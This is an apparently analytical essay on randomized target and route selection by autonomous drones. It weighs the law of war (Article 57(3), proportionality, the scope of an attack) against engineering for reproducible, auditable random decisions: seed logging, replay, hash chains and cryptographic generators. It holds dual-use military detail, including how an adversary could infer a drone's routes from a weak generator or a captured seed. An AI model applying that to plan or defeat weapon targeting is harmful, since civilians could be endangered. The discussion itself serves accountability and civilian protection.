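Choosing by coin flip appears to breach Article 57(3) whenever the result is the west depot. Two civilian casualties may not be excessive for a fuel depot, so the attack could pass the proportionality test, but the commander could have gained the same advantage with less danger to civilians by attacking the other depot. Changing the odds doesn't solve this problem. If the drone attacked the west depot only one time in a hundred, average civilian casualties would fall to about 0.12, but that one attack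 would still be on the depot where civilians face more danger.

Article 57(3) is about choosing between objectives, even if the commander claims to have chosen only a mixture and left the choice of the depot to the coin. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari points out that selecting, including in Article 57(3), presupposes alternatives and criteria for telling them apart. The treaty's criterion is danger to civilians, and the result of a fair coin toss doesn't depend on that danger.

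If the commander needs to destroy both depots, the objection does not apply. The expected total is 2.1 casualties in either order, so the drone can choose the order at random, provided that the second attack would still be necessary after the first.

The United States has not joined the treaty. According to Just Security's *The Defense Department Stands Alone on Target Selection*, the 2015 edition of the Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* denied that Article 57(3) reflects customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty. The manual's only support was a 1991 statement by the US Army. Just Security objects that, under that reading, an attacker could lawfully flip a coin between killing more civilians and killing fewer.

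Its example is a supply line that runs along one road through a city and another through empty countryside. Cutting either road stops the supplies, but attacking the city road would kill at least ten civilians. Under the manual, the attacker may choose the city road as long as ten deaths are not excessive. Yet the manual also required commanders to choose the less dangerous of two weapons when it offers the same advantage, and the same reasoning seems to apply to targets. The ICRC considers the rule on choosing targets customary and found no contrary practice apart from the Army's statement. The department revised the manual in July 2023, so a lawyer should check the current wording.

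### Unpredictability as a military advantage

The best defense of the coin flip is that always attacking the same depot doesn't offer a similar advantage, because a predictable attacker fails more often. Suppose the enemy has one air-defense battery for two depots, and an attack succeeds 40% of the time against the guarded depot and 90% of the time against the other. If the drone always attacks the east depot, the enemy will put the battery there and the drone will succeed 40% of the time. If the drone flips a coin, it will succeed 65% of the time, wherever the battery is.

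The gain comes from choosing at random, not from any advantage of the west depot itself. If the enemy responds to the coin flip by guarding each depot half the time, an attack on either has a 65% chance of success. The advantages are therefore similar on any given day, so Article 57(3) favors the east depot. Attacking the west depot that day helps only because it keeps later attacks unpredictable.

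The defense therefore depends on counting several attacks together. Ten states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, have emphasized that military advantage should be assessed for an attack "as a whole". The ICRC replies that even an attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits, and that speculative advantages don't count in a proportionality assessment. A planned two-week series of strikes on the depots might qualify as an attack as a whole, but a general wish to be unpredictable for the rest of the war would not.

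Even if the defense succeeds, the commander has to justify the added casualties. Each coin flip adds 0.95 expected casualties and raises the chance of success by 0.25, which comes to 3.8 expected casualties for each additional depot destroyed. The commander would also have to show that no safer option, such as attacking the east depot from a random direction or sending decoys to the west one, would work nearly as well.

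If commanders did not have to offer some proof, they could use the same legal defense for any pair of targets, and Article 57(3) would no longer restrict anyone. A commander who relies on this defense should at least have evidence that the enemy moves its batteries in response to past attacks. If scouts report that the battery is at the east depot today, the commander does not need to flip a coin. The chance of success is then 40% at the east depot and 90% at the west, so the advantages are arguably no longer similar, and the commander can choose the west depot, subject to proportionality.

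### An empty night or a market day

Now suppose the drone has one target, a depot beside a market square, and picks one of fourteen times in the week at random.

| Time | Number per week | Expected civilian casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 7 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary day | 6 | 0.5 |
| Market day | 1 | 6 |

If all fourteen times are equally likely, the average is 0.67 casualties. If the drone attacks only at night, it is 0.05.

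Article 57(3) doesn't apply because there is only one objective. The relevant duty is to take feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods, which lawyers generally understand to include timing. Leaving out the market day is clearly feasible. It reduces average casualties to 0.26 and lowers the entropy of the choice only from 3.81 to 3.70 bits.

Restricting attacks to the seven nights removes another 0.89 bits of entropy, but the drone can regain this by also choosing the hour at random. With six possible hours each night, it has 42 equally likely times and an entropy of 5.39 bits, more than it had at the start. The enemy would still know to expect attacks after dark, and a commander might have a good reason to attack by day, for example if the fuel trucks are at the depot only then. That reason would have to outweigh the added danger to civilians, and wanting a longer list of possible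 times would not be enough.

A safe time can also become dangerous after the draw. If the software draws a time on Monday for an attack on Thursday night, and the town then moves a festival to that night, the commander has to cancel the attack. The ICRC maintains that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own, and that attackers must keep their information up to date until launch and, where feasible, during the attack. Somebody therefore has to recheck the chosen time and be able to stop the drone.

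### Judging each draw or the average

To illustrate the dispute, suppose that destroying a depot justified at most 1.5 expected casualties, although the law sets no such number. The coin flip between the east and west depots would meet this limit, with an average of 1.05 expected casualties, but an attack on the west depot, judged alone, would exceed it with 2.

One argument for using the average is that proportionality already relies on expected values. If there is a 1% chance that a bus will pass the depot, the commander multiplies the casualties on the bus by 0.01, so it may seem inconsistent not to multiply the casualties at the west depot by 0.5.

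The two cases differ because the commander can find out which depot the drone has drawn, but not whether the bus will come. Once the commander knows the result, the expected harm is 2, and the duty to cancel applies. Averaging would also let commanders attack almost anything. A target with ten expected casualties would be allowed if they put it on a list with nine harmless targets and drew one at random, since the average would be 1. Article 57 prohibits launching "any attack" expected to cause excessive harm, which is hard to reconcile with excusing an attack because the other targets on the list were harmless.

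The argument for averaging is stronger if the drone makes the draw after it has lost radio contact, because nobody can then cancel the strike and the commander's last decision was about the mixture. But the commander knew before launch that the drone might draw the west depot, and could have left it off the list. The ICRC's position would lead to the same result, since it holds that people who activate an autonomous weapon must ensure in advance that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law.

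Each draw has to be lawful, but a draw can be lawful even if some of its possible outcomes are harmful. For each draw, the commander averages over wind, traffic and anything else nobody can know at the time. The figure to judge for route C over a crowd is therefore 0.01. Designers can filter out any draw that fails the test.

The ICRC comes closest to discussing randomness when it considers swarms whose behavior people can predict only as probability distributions. It doubts that a commander could anticipate the effects of such a swarm, and concludes that such weapons, when based on machine learning, would probably be indiscriminate by nature. This conclusion need not apply to every randomized weapon, because the ICRC was writing about emergent behavior, which nobody designed and whose range nobody knows for certain. If a weapon chooses at random between two depots that people have already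 checked, there are only two possible results, and a commander can assess both.

### The launch or each engagement

The dispute over averages is partly about what counts as one attack. Article 49 of the treaty defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" but does not specify where one attack ends and the next begins.

Jonathan Kwik's *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024) examines what counts as one attack when a weapon is autonomous. In an example published by the Asser Institute (2024), where Kwik works, a commander activates an autonomous weapon at noon and it fires seven shots at four tanks. The commander activates it again at three o'clock, and it fires six shots at four other tanks. That is thirteen attacks if each shot counts as one, eight if each target does, and two if each activation does. Kwik's method, which considers how close the shots are in time and space,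 gives five. A narrow definition of an attack protects civilians better because commanders have to make more legal assessments, but counting every shot could make autonomous weapons unusable.

For a randomized weapon, a broad definition of "attack" lets safe strikes compensate for a dangerous one. Suppose the drone strikes three depots on one flight, with expected casualties of 0.1, 0.2 and 2, and that striking each depot again justifies at most 1.5. If the launch is the attack, the total of 2.3 is well below the combined limit of 4.5. If each engagement is a separate attack, the third is unlawful because its expected casualties exceed the limit of 1.5.

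The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. It reasons that people must make the legal assessments and that activation is their last chance to do so. It also relies on Amended Protocol II, under which the way forces place a mine determines whether the mine is indiscriminate, long before anyone steps on it. ICRC (2026) repeats that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions presuppose context-specific assessments.

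Sari disagrees about the timing, arguing that the duty to verify applies to the particular person or object the weapon will strike. Attackers therefore can't fully discharge it before the weapon has found its target. They may know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the vehicle in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or a truck. They can't settle proportionality at activation either, because they have to know that a target is a military objective before weighing the harm to civilians around it.

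The expected harm can change at each stage. For the coin flip, it might develop like this:

| Moment | What people know | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|
| The commander approves the coin flip | The odds | 1.05 |
| The software makes the draw | The target is the west depot | 2 |
| The drone arrives | Families are sheltering beside the depot | 6 |

In the ICRC's view, before activating the drone the commander must allow for reasonably foreseeable changes, such as the arrival of the families. In Sari's view, part of the duty to verify the target continues after activation, so a person or the machine has to perform it. Neither view supports relying on the 1.05. The simplest solution is to choose the depot at random before launch, so that people can check it while they can still change the plan.

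Article 57 applies to the people who plan or decide on an attack with any weapon, so it makes little difference here whether a drone that picks at random between two named depots counts as an autonomous weapon. Sari notes that the UN expert group's June 2026 draft excluded systems for which people determine the "specific target or group of targets". Two named depots could be such a group, so the drone might not count.

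UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has found that it is still uncertain how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. Sari cites a 2021 study that left open how far in advance attackers may make their assessments and how long those assessments stay valid. The answers affect anyone who wants to approve a random schedule of attacks for a week or a month.

### How randomizing could spare civilians

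Randomizing is easiest to defend when every option is lawful and nearly as safe as the others. If the west depot's expected casualties were 0.12 instead of 2, a coin flip would add only 0.01 casualties per attack compared with always attacking the east depot. Commanders can seldom estimate civilian harm accurately enough to distinguish 0.12 from 0.1, so they could reasonably treat the depots as equally dangerous. Article 57(3) would then give no reason to prefer either.

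If each attack endangers civilians equally, whether or not it succeeds, a coin flip could even reduce civilian harm by making attacks succeed more often, so the drone makes fewer of them. Raising its chance of success from 40% to 65% cuts the average number of attacks needed to destroy a depot from 2.5 to about 1.5.

| Plan | Casualties per attack | Casualties per depot destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Always attack east | 0.10 | 0.25 |
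| Coin flip, west depot at 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Coin flip, west depot at 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Coin flip, west depot at 2 | 1.05 | 1.62 |

The coin flip saves lives as long as the west depot's figure is below 0.225. At 0.2, the west depot is twice as dangerous as the east one, so attacking it appears to breach Article 57(3), yet always attacking the east depot would harm slightly more civilians by the time a depot was destroyed. A commander could argue that the rule should apply to the whole series of attacks. But the saving is small and depends on guesses about how the enemy will respond, so it is a weak reason to depart from the ordinary reading. At 2, the coin flip causes more than six times as much harm as always attacking the east depot, so the argument fails.

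### What civilians lose

Unpredictability also affects civilians trying to avoid attacks. If attacks come only at night and at the east depot, people who live nearby can sleep elsewhere. If an attack may come at any hour at either depot, they can't plan around it, and neither can people near the west depot. Casualty estimates based on where people usually are can miss this effect, because they don't account for the harm people would have avoided if they had known what to expect.

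A warning can restore some of this protection, but randomizing makes effective warnings more difficult. A warning that gave the hour would also reveal it to the enemy. One that covered every possible time and both depots might keep the residents of two neighborhoods away from home for a week, and many would return early. The ICRC argues that if an autonomous weapon makes an effective warning impossible, the attacker may have to use another feasible weapon or method that allows one. The same reasoning should apply to a random schedule when a fixed one would allow a warning.

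The commander can reduce the conflict by randomizing only what civilians don't use to protect themselves. For example, the commander can warn residents to stay away from the east depot after dark and still choose the night, the hour and the drone's direction of approach at random. Residents can act on the warning without knowing those details, and the enemy learns little from it if it already expects attacks on its fuel.

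## Recording and replaying random decisions

Whether a commander took enough care can depend on which target or route the drone randomly selected, and on when anyone could have known about the selection. After the mission, people can establish these facts only from a record. A good record also lets them replay the decision, which means running the same software on the recorded inputs and random seed to get the same result.

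### From a seed to a route

A pseudorandom generator keeps a number called its state, and a fixed formula turns each state into the next. The seed is the starting state. Real generators have an enormous number of possible states, but a toy version with sixteen works the same way. To get the next state, it multiplies the current one by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Dividing the new state by 16 gives a number between 0 and 1. The drone flies route A if that number is below 0.5, B if it is at least 0.5 but below 0.8, and C otherwise. With a seed of 7, the first eight missions are:

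| Mission | Calculation | New state | State ÷ 16 | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 7 + 3 = 38 | 6 | 0.375 | A |
| 2 | 5 × 6 + 3 = 33 | 1 | 0.0625 | A |
| 3 | 5 × 1 + 3 = 8 | 8 | 0.5 | B |
| 4 | 5 × 8 + 3 = 43 | 11 | 0.6875 | B |
| 5 | 5 × 11 + 3 = 58 | 10 | 0.625 | B |
| 6 | 5 × 10 + 3 = 53 | 5 | 0.3125 | A |
| 7 | 5 × 5 + 3 = 28 | 12 | 0.75 | B |
| 8 | 5 × 12 + 3 = 63 | 15 | 0.9375 | C |

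Anyone who starts from 7 gets the same eight routes. The toy is too small for a real drone, because it repeats after 16 missions and picks C 18.75% of the time instead of 20%.

The seed alone doesn't determine the route. On mission 3 the random number is 0.5, which selects route B under the ordinary probabilities. But if the software detects a crowd and removes route C, the probability of A rises to 0.625, and the same 0.5 selects route A. To reproduce a decision, an investigator therefore needs the seed, the exact software and the inputs. The investigator also needs to know how many random numbers the software had already used, because one extra draw would shift every later route by a row.

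### Logging the seed, the draw or the probabilities

| Logged item | What an investigator can do with it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Recompute every draw, if replay works | Nearly everything, if the software or inputs are missing |
| Each draw | See what the software picked, and count how often | Whether the odds at that moment were the approved ones |
| All action probabilities | Check the odds against the certificate | Which action the software picked, unless the log also has the draw |

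A seed takes the least storage, at a few bytes, but it is useful only if replay works, whereas the draws and probabilities are useful even if replay fails. If a log shows only that the drone randomly chose route C, which passed over a crowd, nobody can tell whether C had a probability of 0.2 or 0.6.

Logged probabilities also help analysts estimate how a different policy would have performed. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that did this for choices such as which news story to show. The system logged the situation, the action, its probability and the result. Suppose the drone's log covers 1,000 missions over crowds, of which 200 used route C and two of those harmed someone. To estimate the harm if C had a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.2, an analyst gives each harmful mission a weight of one half, as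 in importance sampling. This gives an estimate of one harmful mission per 1,000 without any new flights, but two events are too few for a precise figure. The method can't evaluate a route that had a logged probability of zero.

These logs often contain errors. On Microsoft's news site, editors sometimes overrode the system's choice by locking a story in place. Agarwal and colleagues found that typical systems record only the editors' story, alongside the probability of the story the system chose. The drone's log would have the same fault if the software drew route C, a safety monitor sent the drone home, and the log showed "return home" with route C's probability of 0.2. The log should record both the draw and what the drone then did. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) warns that systems may also record the probabilities incorrectly, so testers should recompute a sample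 of them.

### What a sufficient record contains

A record should identify the software by its hash, a short fingerprint of a file that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file.

| Item | For the drone | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Model and configuration hashes | Fingerprints of the crowd detector, route software and probability file | Shows whether the approved version flew |
| Computing setup | Chip type, software library versions, number of inputs processed together | Reproduces rounding |
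| Sensor inputs | Images, position, and the crowd map as it was at the time | Recreates the situation |
| Clock and message order | When each message arrived, and which ones each decision used | Reproduces timing |
| Generator state | The seed, and the number of draws so far | Recomputes the random number |
| Probabilities | The odds of A, B and C before and after any filter | Allows a check against the certificate |
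| Draw | The random number and the route it selected | Allows a check of the replay |
| Overrides | Actions by filters, monitors and fallbacks | Separates the draw from what the drone did |
| Operator commands | Approvals, cancellations and new probabilities | Separates people's decisions from the software's |

The log needs to include the crowd map's contents, because the map changes every hour and an investigator who later followed a pointer to it would find the wrong data.

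In its September 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends a related practice called cognitive instrumentation. Engineers build in tools that record the system's sensor readings, its internal picture of its surroundings and the steps that led to each decision, during both testing and operation. Testers can then distinguish a coding error from an inadequate algorithm, too little training data or a faulty sensor. The department's examples don't include seeds or action probabilities, so a buyer of a randomized drone should ask for them. The department also warns that the volume of data may be overwhelming, that the tools are costly and scarce, and that even a full record may not make an AI component understandable.

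### Tying each draw to a decision number

An ordinary generator produces its numbers in sequence, so when several parts of a program share it, the number each part gets depends on which draws first. Suppose the drone's route planner and camera control both use the toy generator, which is about to produce 0.75 and then 0.9375. If the planner draws first, it gets 0.75 and picks route B. If the camera control draws a microsecond earlier, the planner gets 0.9375 and picks route C. The processor's timing can therefore change the route even when the seed is the same.

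Counter-based generators avoid this problem. Salmon, Moraes and colleagues (2011), in *Parallel Random Numbers*, define them by the formula

xₙ = bₖ(n)

Here n is a counter, k is a key that serves as the seed, and b is a function that scrambles n thoroughly. The generator can calculate the millionth number directly, without calculating the 999,999 before it. For the drone, n could combine a code for the purpose with a decision number, such as "route, decision 7". The planner would then get the same number for that decision whatever the camera control did, and an investigator could check that number without replaying anything else.

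The counter must never return to an old value under the same key. If a restart set it to zero, the drone would repeat its earlier random numbers, so the drone has to save the counter or load a new key. *Random123*, Salmon and Moraes's documentation for their software library, cautions that the library's generators are unsuitable for security, so a weapon needs a cryptographic generator.

Microsoft's system worked similarly, starting a new random number generator for every decision with a seed made from the decision's identifier and the application's. It also stored the policy version behind each decision and the order in which the system learned from events, so engineers could reproduce both the policy and the random draw.

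### Why the same seed can give a different decision

Computers store most fractions to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives this example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change 10²⁰ at the available precision, so it disappears. Smaller rounding errors can happen in any of the millions of additions that a neural network performs.

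Rounding seldom changes a single random decision. If it moved the boundaries at 0.5 and 0.8 by a millionth each, the route would change only when the random number fell in one of those two gaps, about twice in a million draws. Over 10,000 draws, the chance of at least one change is about 2%. After one changed decision, the machine faces a different situation, and everything that follows can differ too.

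Language models show how quickly this happens, because each new token (a word or part of a word) depends on those before it. Thinking Machines Lab asked one model the same question 1,000 times, with random choice switched off so that it always took the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave a physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

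Thinking Machines Lab traced the differences to batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. Many engineers had instead blamed processors that finish in an unpredictable order. The software picks a fast way to split up its sums for each batch size, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of graphics processors can also change a model's responses. The batch problem affects drones that share a server, but not a drone that runs its own network on one image at a time.

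Late messages can change a decision even when the arithmetic is exact. Many robots run on ROS 2, software that passes messages between a robot's programs. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a planner issues a command every 20 milliseconds, based on the latest objects found in camera images. In one run, the object detector takes slightly longer, so the planner uses image 2 instead of image 3. If that causes a fault, testers may not see it again when they repeat the run. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026) traces such variation to ROS 2's design, which ties the order of its work to physical time.

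Huang and colleagues remove the variation by making every program read its inputs and write its outputs at fixed moments. A result that is ready early is held until the next fixed moment, so the robot acts on slightly older information. The drone's designers could instead log which message each decision used and supply that message again during replay.

Some chips make random bits from physical noise, such as tiny changes in voltage. These bits have no seed, so nobody can regenerate them. Designers can log every bit, or use the noise once to create a seed and log that.

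### The cost of repeatable neural networks

Most measurements of the slowdown come from language models, which use the same kinds of chips as other large neural networks. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, which an improvement then reduced to 42.

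Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported that the repeatable mode slowed SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, by an average of 34%. LMSYS still recommended this mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. A single repeatable request can also slow down all the others in its batch. In *LLM-42* (2026), Gond, Kamath and colleagues found that total output fell from 931 to about 415 tokens per second when one of eleven requests had to be repeatable. Their alternative generates text at full speed, rechecks it under fixed conditions and redoes any part that differs, so it mainly slows the requests that must be repeatable.

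Newer methods cause less slowdown. *EigenAI* (2026) reports about 1.8% more delay, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead of its method for generating text as negligible. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fills each batch to a constant size while the model generates text, which gave 15% to 324% more output than fixing the order of addition for every size. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fast calculations but chooses in advance which ones the program will use. This took 4% to 17% longer per token than normal operation, while existing repeatable modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. These tests used different models and workloads, so their results can't be used to rank the methods, but speed is now a weaker reason to accept a system that nobody can replay.

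A mode advertised as repeatable may still give different results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the repeatable modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular program. On one of two models, every configuration gave some mismatches. On the other, one SGLang configuration matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between text as the model generated it and the same text read back in. An investigator who feeds a logged conversation back into a model could have this problem. Qin and colleagues built their own program with a computer-checked proof of repeatability, and it matched in all 5,488 comparisons, although it was slower than the ordinary modes.

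Keeping a better record may be enough to replay a decision exactly. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced the outputs of unmodified software exactly, given the same type of chip, software versions, division of work between chips and batch size. Of these, only the batch size varies during operation, and logging it adds one whole number per calculation. The exceptions were a few routines in which processors add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces several graphics chips' rounding on an ordinary processor. A similar program could help investigators long after a weapon's chips have gone out of production.

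### Replay as a test

Testers can use replay to find faults before any accident. For the drone, they could proceed as follows:

1. They fly a mission and keep the full record.
2. They replay it and compare every probability and draw with the log.
3. If anything differs, they find the first difference, since later ones may only be consequences of it.
4. They repeat the replay with a busier processor or a different number of threads, neither of which should matter.
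5. They change the seed and check that the routes change. If they don't, the drone isn't using the seed that it logs.

A mismatch between the recording and the replay indicates incidental nondeterminism, a missing input or altered software. If 2,995 independent decisions replay without a mismatch, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that the mismatch rate is below 0.1%. An exact replay does not mean that the drone behaves well, because a dangerous policy can also replay exactly.

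Thousands of replays can take a long time. Huang and colleagues built a simulator that identifies which calculations depend on each other and runs the rest in parallel. On 256 processor cores, it was up to 228 times as fast as running the calculations one after another and produced the same behavior.

Engineers can also run new software on old records to see which decisions an update changes. This works only until the new software chooses a different action from the old one. If the old version flew route A and the new one picks route B, the recorded images show the wrong route, and engineers need a simulator for the rest of the mission.

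### Seeds that developers have already seen

If developers know the test seeds, they can make a drone pass without making it safer. Suppose a contractor must show 299 simulated flights without harm on route C, which passes over crowds, and the drone's true harm rate there is 0.02, twice the limit. With new seeds, the drone has about a 0.24% chance of passing. But a contractor who tries 1,000 sets of seeds has about a 91% chance of finding at least one with which the drone passes.

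The same thing can happen without any intent to cheat. Engineers run a fixed list of seeds, fix whatever fails, and run the list again. Eventually every seed passes, but the fixes may cover only those particular sequences of events.

Testers can prevent this by choosing new seeds after the contractor has handed over the final software and its hash. Old seeds are useful for checking that a corrected fault has not returned, but those runs shouldn't count toward the 299. If the drone fails and the contractor changes the software, the next test needs new seeds.

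### Making changes to a log visible

The people who keep a log may have reasons to change it after an accident. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. For each new entry eᵢ, the software calculates

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

where H is the hash function and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous result. If someone changes entry 40 from route C to route B, every hash from the fortieth on changes too. The person could recalculate them all, so the drone has to send its latest hash regularly to an office outside the unit that flies it. A recalculated chain would not match the copy held there.

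The chain can't show whether an entry was true when the drone wrote it, and it doesn't protect entries made after the last hash left the drone. Replay can partly check whether an entry was true. As Cankaya points out, rounding errors act as a fingerprint of the hardware and software, so a log from a different version of the crowd detector would probably differ from the replay in the last digits.

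The unit can also prove that it did not pick a convenient seed afterward. Before the mission, it gives the outside office a hash of the seed, and after the mission it reveals the seed so that the office can check it against the hash. The seed has to be long and random. With only sixteen possible seeds, as in the toy generator, anyone could find the right one by hashing them all.

### Limited storage and lost drones

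Decisions take up little space compared with sensor data. If the drone logs ten decisions a second at 500 bytes each, a two-hour mission produces 36 megabytes. One uncompressed high-definition color camera at 30 images a second would produce about 1.3 terabytes in the same time.

Ordinary video compression discards detail, so the crowd detector might give a different answer when investigators run it on the stored images. Designers can avoid this by compressing each image before it reaches the detector, so that the detector and the log use identical data. Storing only the detector's output takes less space, but investigators could then replay only the choice of route and could not check whether the detector had missed a crowd. A reasonable compromise is to permanently save the images from the minutes around a route choice, an override or a weapon release, and to continuously overwrite the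 rest as they age.

Missiles and one-way attack drones usually destroy their logs along with themselves. If such a weapon makes its random choices before launch, the launcher can keep a full record of them. The weapon could radio back a few dozen bytes for each later choice, although an enemy may jam the signal or use it to locate the weapon.

If the launcher keeps a copy of the key to a counter-based generator, investigators can recompute every random number that the weapon could have used. They still would not know what its sensors detected in the last seconds, so they would not know which probabilities applied. For example, if the random number was 0.7, the weapon turned left if the chance of a left turn was above 0.7 and right if it was lower, but investigators could not tell which way it turned.

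## Keeping random behavior secret from an adversary

The same seed that lets an investigator replay the drone's choice of route would let an enemy predict it. With the toy generator and a seed of 7, the drone flies route C on its eighth mission. An enemy who knew this could put its only ambush team on route C that morning and be sure of catching the drone, instead of catching it half the time at best.

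The investigator needs to know the random draws the drone has already made, while the enemy mostly wants to know the next ones. Designers can therefore give the investigator what they need without helping the enemy, as long as the drone doesn't carry a secret that reveals both past and future draws.

### Why ordinary generators are unsafe

An enemy may be able to work out the seed by watching the drone, without stealing it. Suppose the enemy knows the toy generator's formula and sees the drone fly routes A, A and B, in that order. Of the sixteen possible seeds, only seed 7 produces that sequence, so the enemy can now predict every later route. Observing four routes is always enough to identify the seed.

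Many real generators have a similar weakness. The Mersenne Twister, which Python's standard random module uses, has good statistical properties and is popular for simulations. Its state consists of 624 numbers, each 32 bits long. The step that turns the state into output is reversible, as the cryptographer David Wong explains, so each output reveals one of those numbers. After 624 outputs in a row, an observer can copy the state and calculate every later output. The security firm Schutzwerk did this in under ten seconds on ordinary hardware. An observer can also recover the state from enough fragments of outputs, because each output bit is a fixed sum of state bits. *Reverse engineering Mersenne Twister with Linear Algebra* (Cook, 2026) does this by solving linear equations.

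An enemy who sees only routes learns much less from each draw. If the drone uses one output per route, a flight on A or B reveals one bit of that output, and a flight on C reveals two. The enemy would have to watch roughly 17,000 flights by the same drone, which flies only 500. But if the drone's radio takes its message numbers from the same generator, the enemy could collect 624 full outputs in minutes.

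Short seeds are easier to attack. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, all of which a computer can try within hours. Each observed route provides 1.49 bits of information on average, so after about thirty routes, normally only one seed would fit them all.

### What a cryptographic generator guarantees

A cryptographic generator uses a secret key and a function whose outputs nobody knows how to predict without the key. The counter-based formula from the previous section, xₙ = bₖ(n), is such a generator if b is a strong cipher, such as AES, and k is its key. Someone who knows the algorithm and has seen any practical number of outputs, but doesn't have the key, can't guess the next bit noticeably better than by tossing a coin. An enemy with one ambush team would therefore still catch the drone at most half the time, however many flights it had watched.

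This guarantee has no mathematical proof. It rests on the fact that cryptographers have tried for a long time to break the best ciphers and failed. It also fails if the key leaks or is easy to guess. *Special Publication 800-90A*, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore requires a seed to be at least as unpredictable as the generator's stated security strength. A generator with 256-bit security needs a seed with at least 256 bits of entropy, which leaves too many possibilities for any computer to search.

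### What a captured drone gives away

Suppose an enemy recovers one of the twenty drones intact and reads its memory. If the whole fleet shares one seed, the enemy can calculate every route any of the drones has flown or will fly, even if each drone combines the seed with its own serial number so that the routes look independent. The exposure lasts until the drones' owners replace the seed, which they may not do if they believe the missing drone burned.

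A separate key for each drone and mission limits the damage. The base keeps a master key K and calculates

k = H(K, drone number, mission number)

where H is a cryptographic hash function, which nobody can practically run backward. Technicians load only k. An enemy who captures it learns the draws of one mission, but can't work out K or any other key. An investigator at the base can still recalculate the key for any mission from K. The disadvantage is that a drone stationed away from base for a week needs a week's keys, and capturing it exposes all of them.

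A weapon that makes many draws in flight, such as one that picks a new turn every few seconds, can also replace its key after each draw:

1. It calculates the random number from the current key: xᵢ = H(kᵢ, "draw").
2. It calculates the next key: kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ, "next").
3. It erases kᵢ.

An enemy who captures the weapon after a thousand draws gets the next key but can't recover the earlier ones. NIST calls this property backtracking resistance. The toy generator lacks it. From a state of 6, anyone can subtract 3, multiply by 13 and take the remainder after division by 16 to recover the seed, 7. Past draws can remain valuable after a drone is lost. For example, if it chose at random where to drop hidden sensors, a list of its draws would show where they are.

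Anyone with the current key can calculate later draws, even if the old keys have been erased. This matters if an enemy secretly copies the key during maintenance and the drone keeps flying. To recover, the drone has to mix in new randomness that the enemy can't see, such as physical noise from a chip. It also has to log that randomness for replay.

| Arrangement | Draws exposed by capture | What the base needs for replay |
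|---|---|---|
| One seed for the fleet | All draws by all drones | The seed |
| A key per drone and mission | All draws on missions whose keys are on board | The master key |
| The same, with each key erased after its draw | Only later draws on those missions | The master key |
| The same, with new noise added regularly | Only draws until the next addition | The master key and the logged noise |

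Keys are hard to erase from flash storage, which often writes new data in a different place and leaves the old copy intact, so they should stay in memory that the software can overwrite in place. In *An Analysis of the NIST SP 800-90A Standard*, Woodage and Shumow reached mixed conclusions about the three generators now in the standard, so designers should check that the exact version they use protects past draws.

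### Logs that only the base can read

Erasing keys is pointless if the drone also carries a readable log of every draw. Public-key encryption solves this problem with a pair of keys. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a message, but only someone with the private key can read it. The drone carries the public key, and the private key never leaves the base. For each log entry, the drone would do the following:

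1. It creates a new temporary key and encrypts the entry with it, which is fast.
2. It encrypts the temporary key with the base's public key and stores the result beside the entry.
3. It erases the temporary key and the readable entry.

After that, neither the drone nor anyone who captures it can read its old entries. If the drone returns, the base can decrypt the whole log, including any noise the generator used.

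Encryption doesn't show who wrote an entry. Anyone with the public key could write a false log, so the drone still needs a hash chain and regular reports to an outside office. If the generator is weak, an adversary could guess the temporary keys and read the log. Nobody could read any of the logs if the base lost its private key, and a dishonest official who copied the key could read them all. The base can reduce both risks by splitting the private key into three parts, any two of which are enough to use it.

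An enemy could also replace the public key on the drone with their own. The drone would then encrypt its log so that only the enemy could read it, and nobody at the base would notice until they tried to decrypt it. Technicians should therefore check the key's hash before each flight.

### Proving that nobody chose the draw

Secrecy makes it easier for the drone's own operators to cheat. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* that any result a random process could have produced looks consistent with its rules. A person can rerun a program until it gives the preferred result, then report only that run. A unit that wanted to fly route C would have an 89% chance of finding a seed that selected it within ten tries. If the unit preferred the west depot to the east one, and a coin flip decided between them, it would have a 97% chance of getting the west depot within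 five tries.

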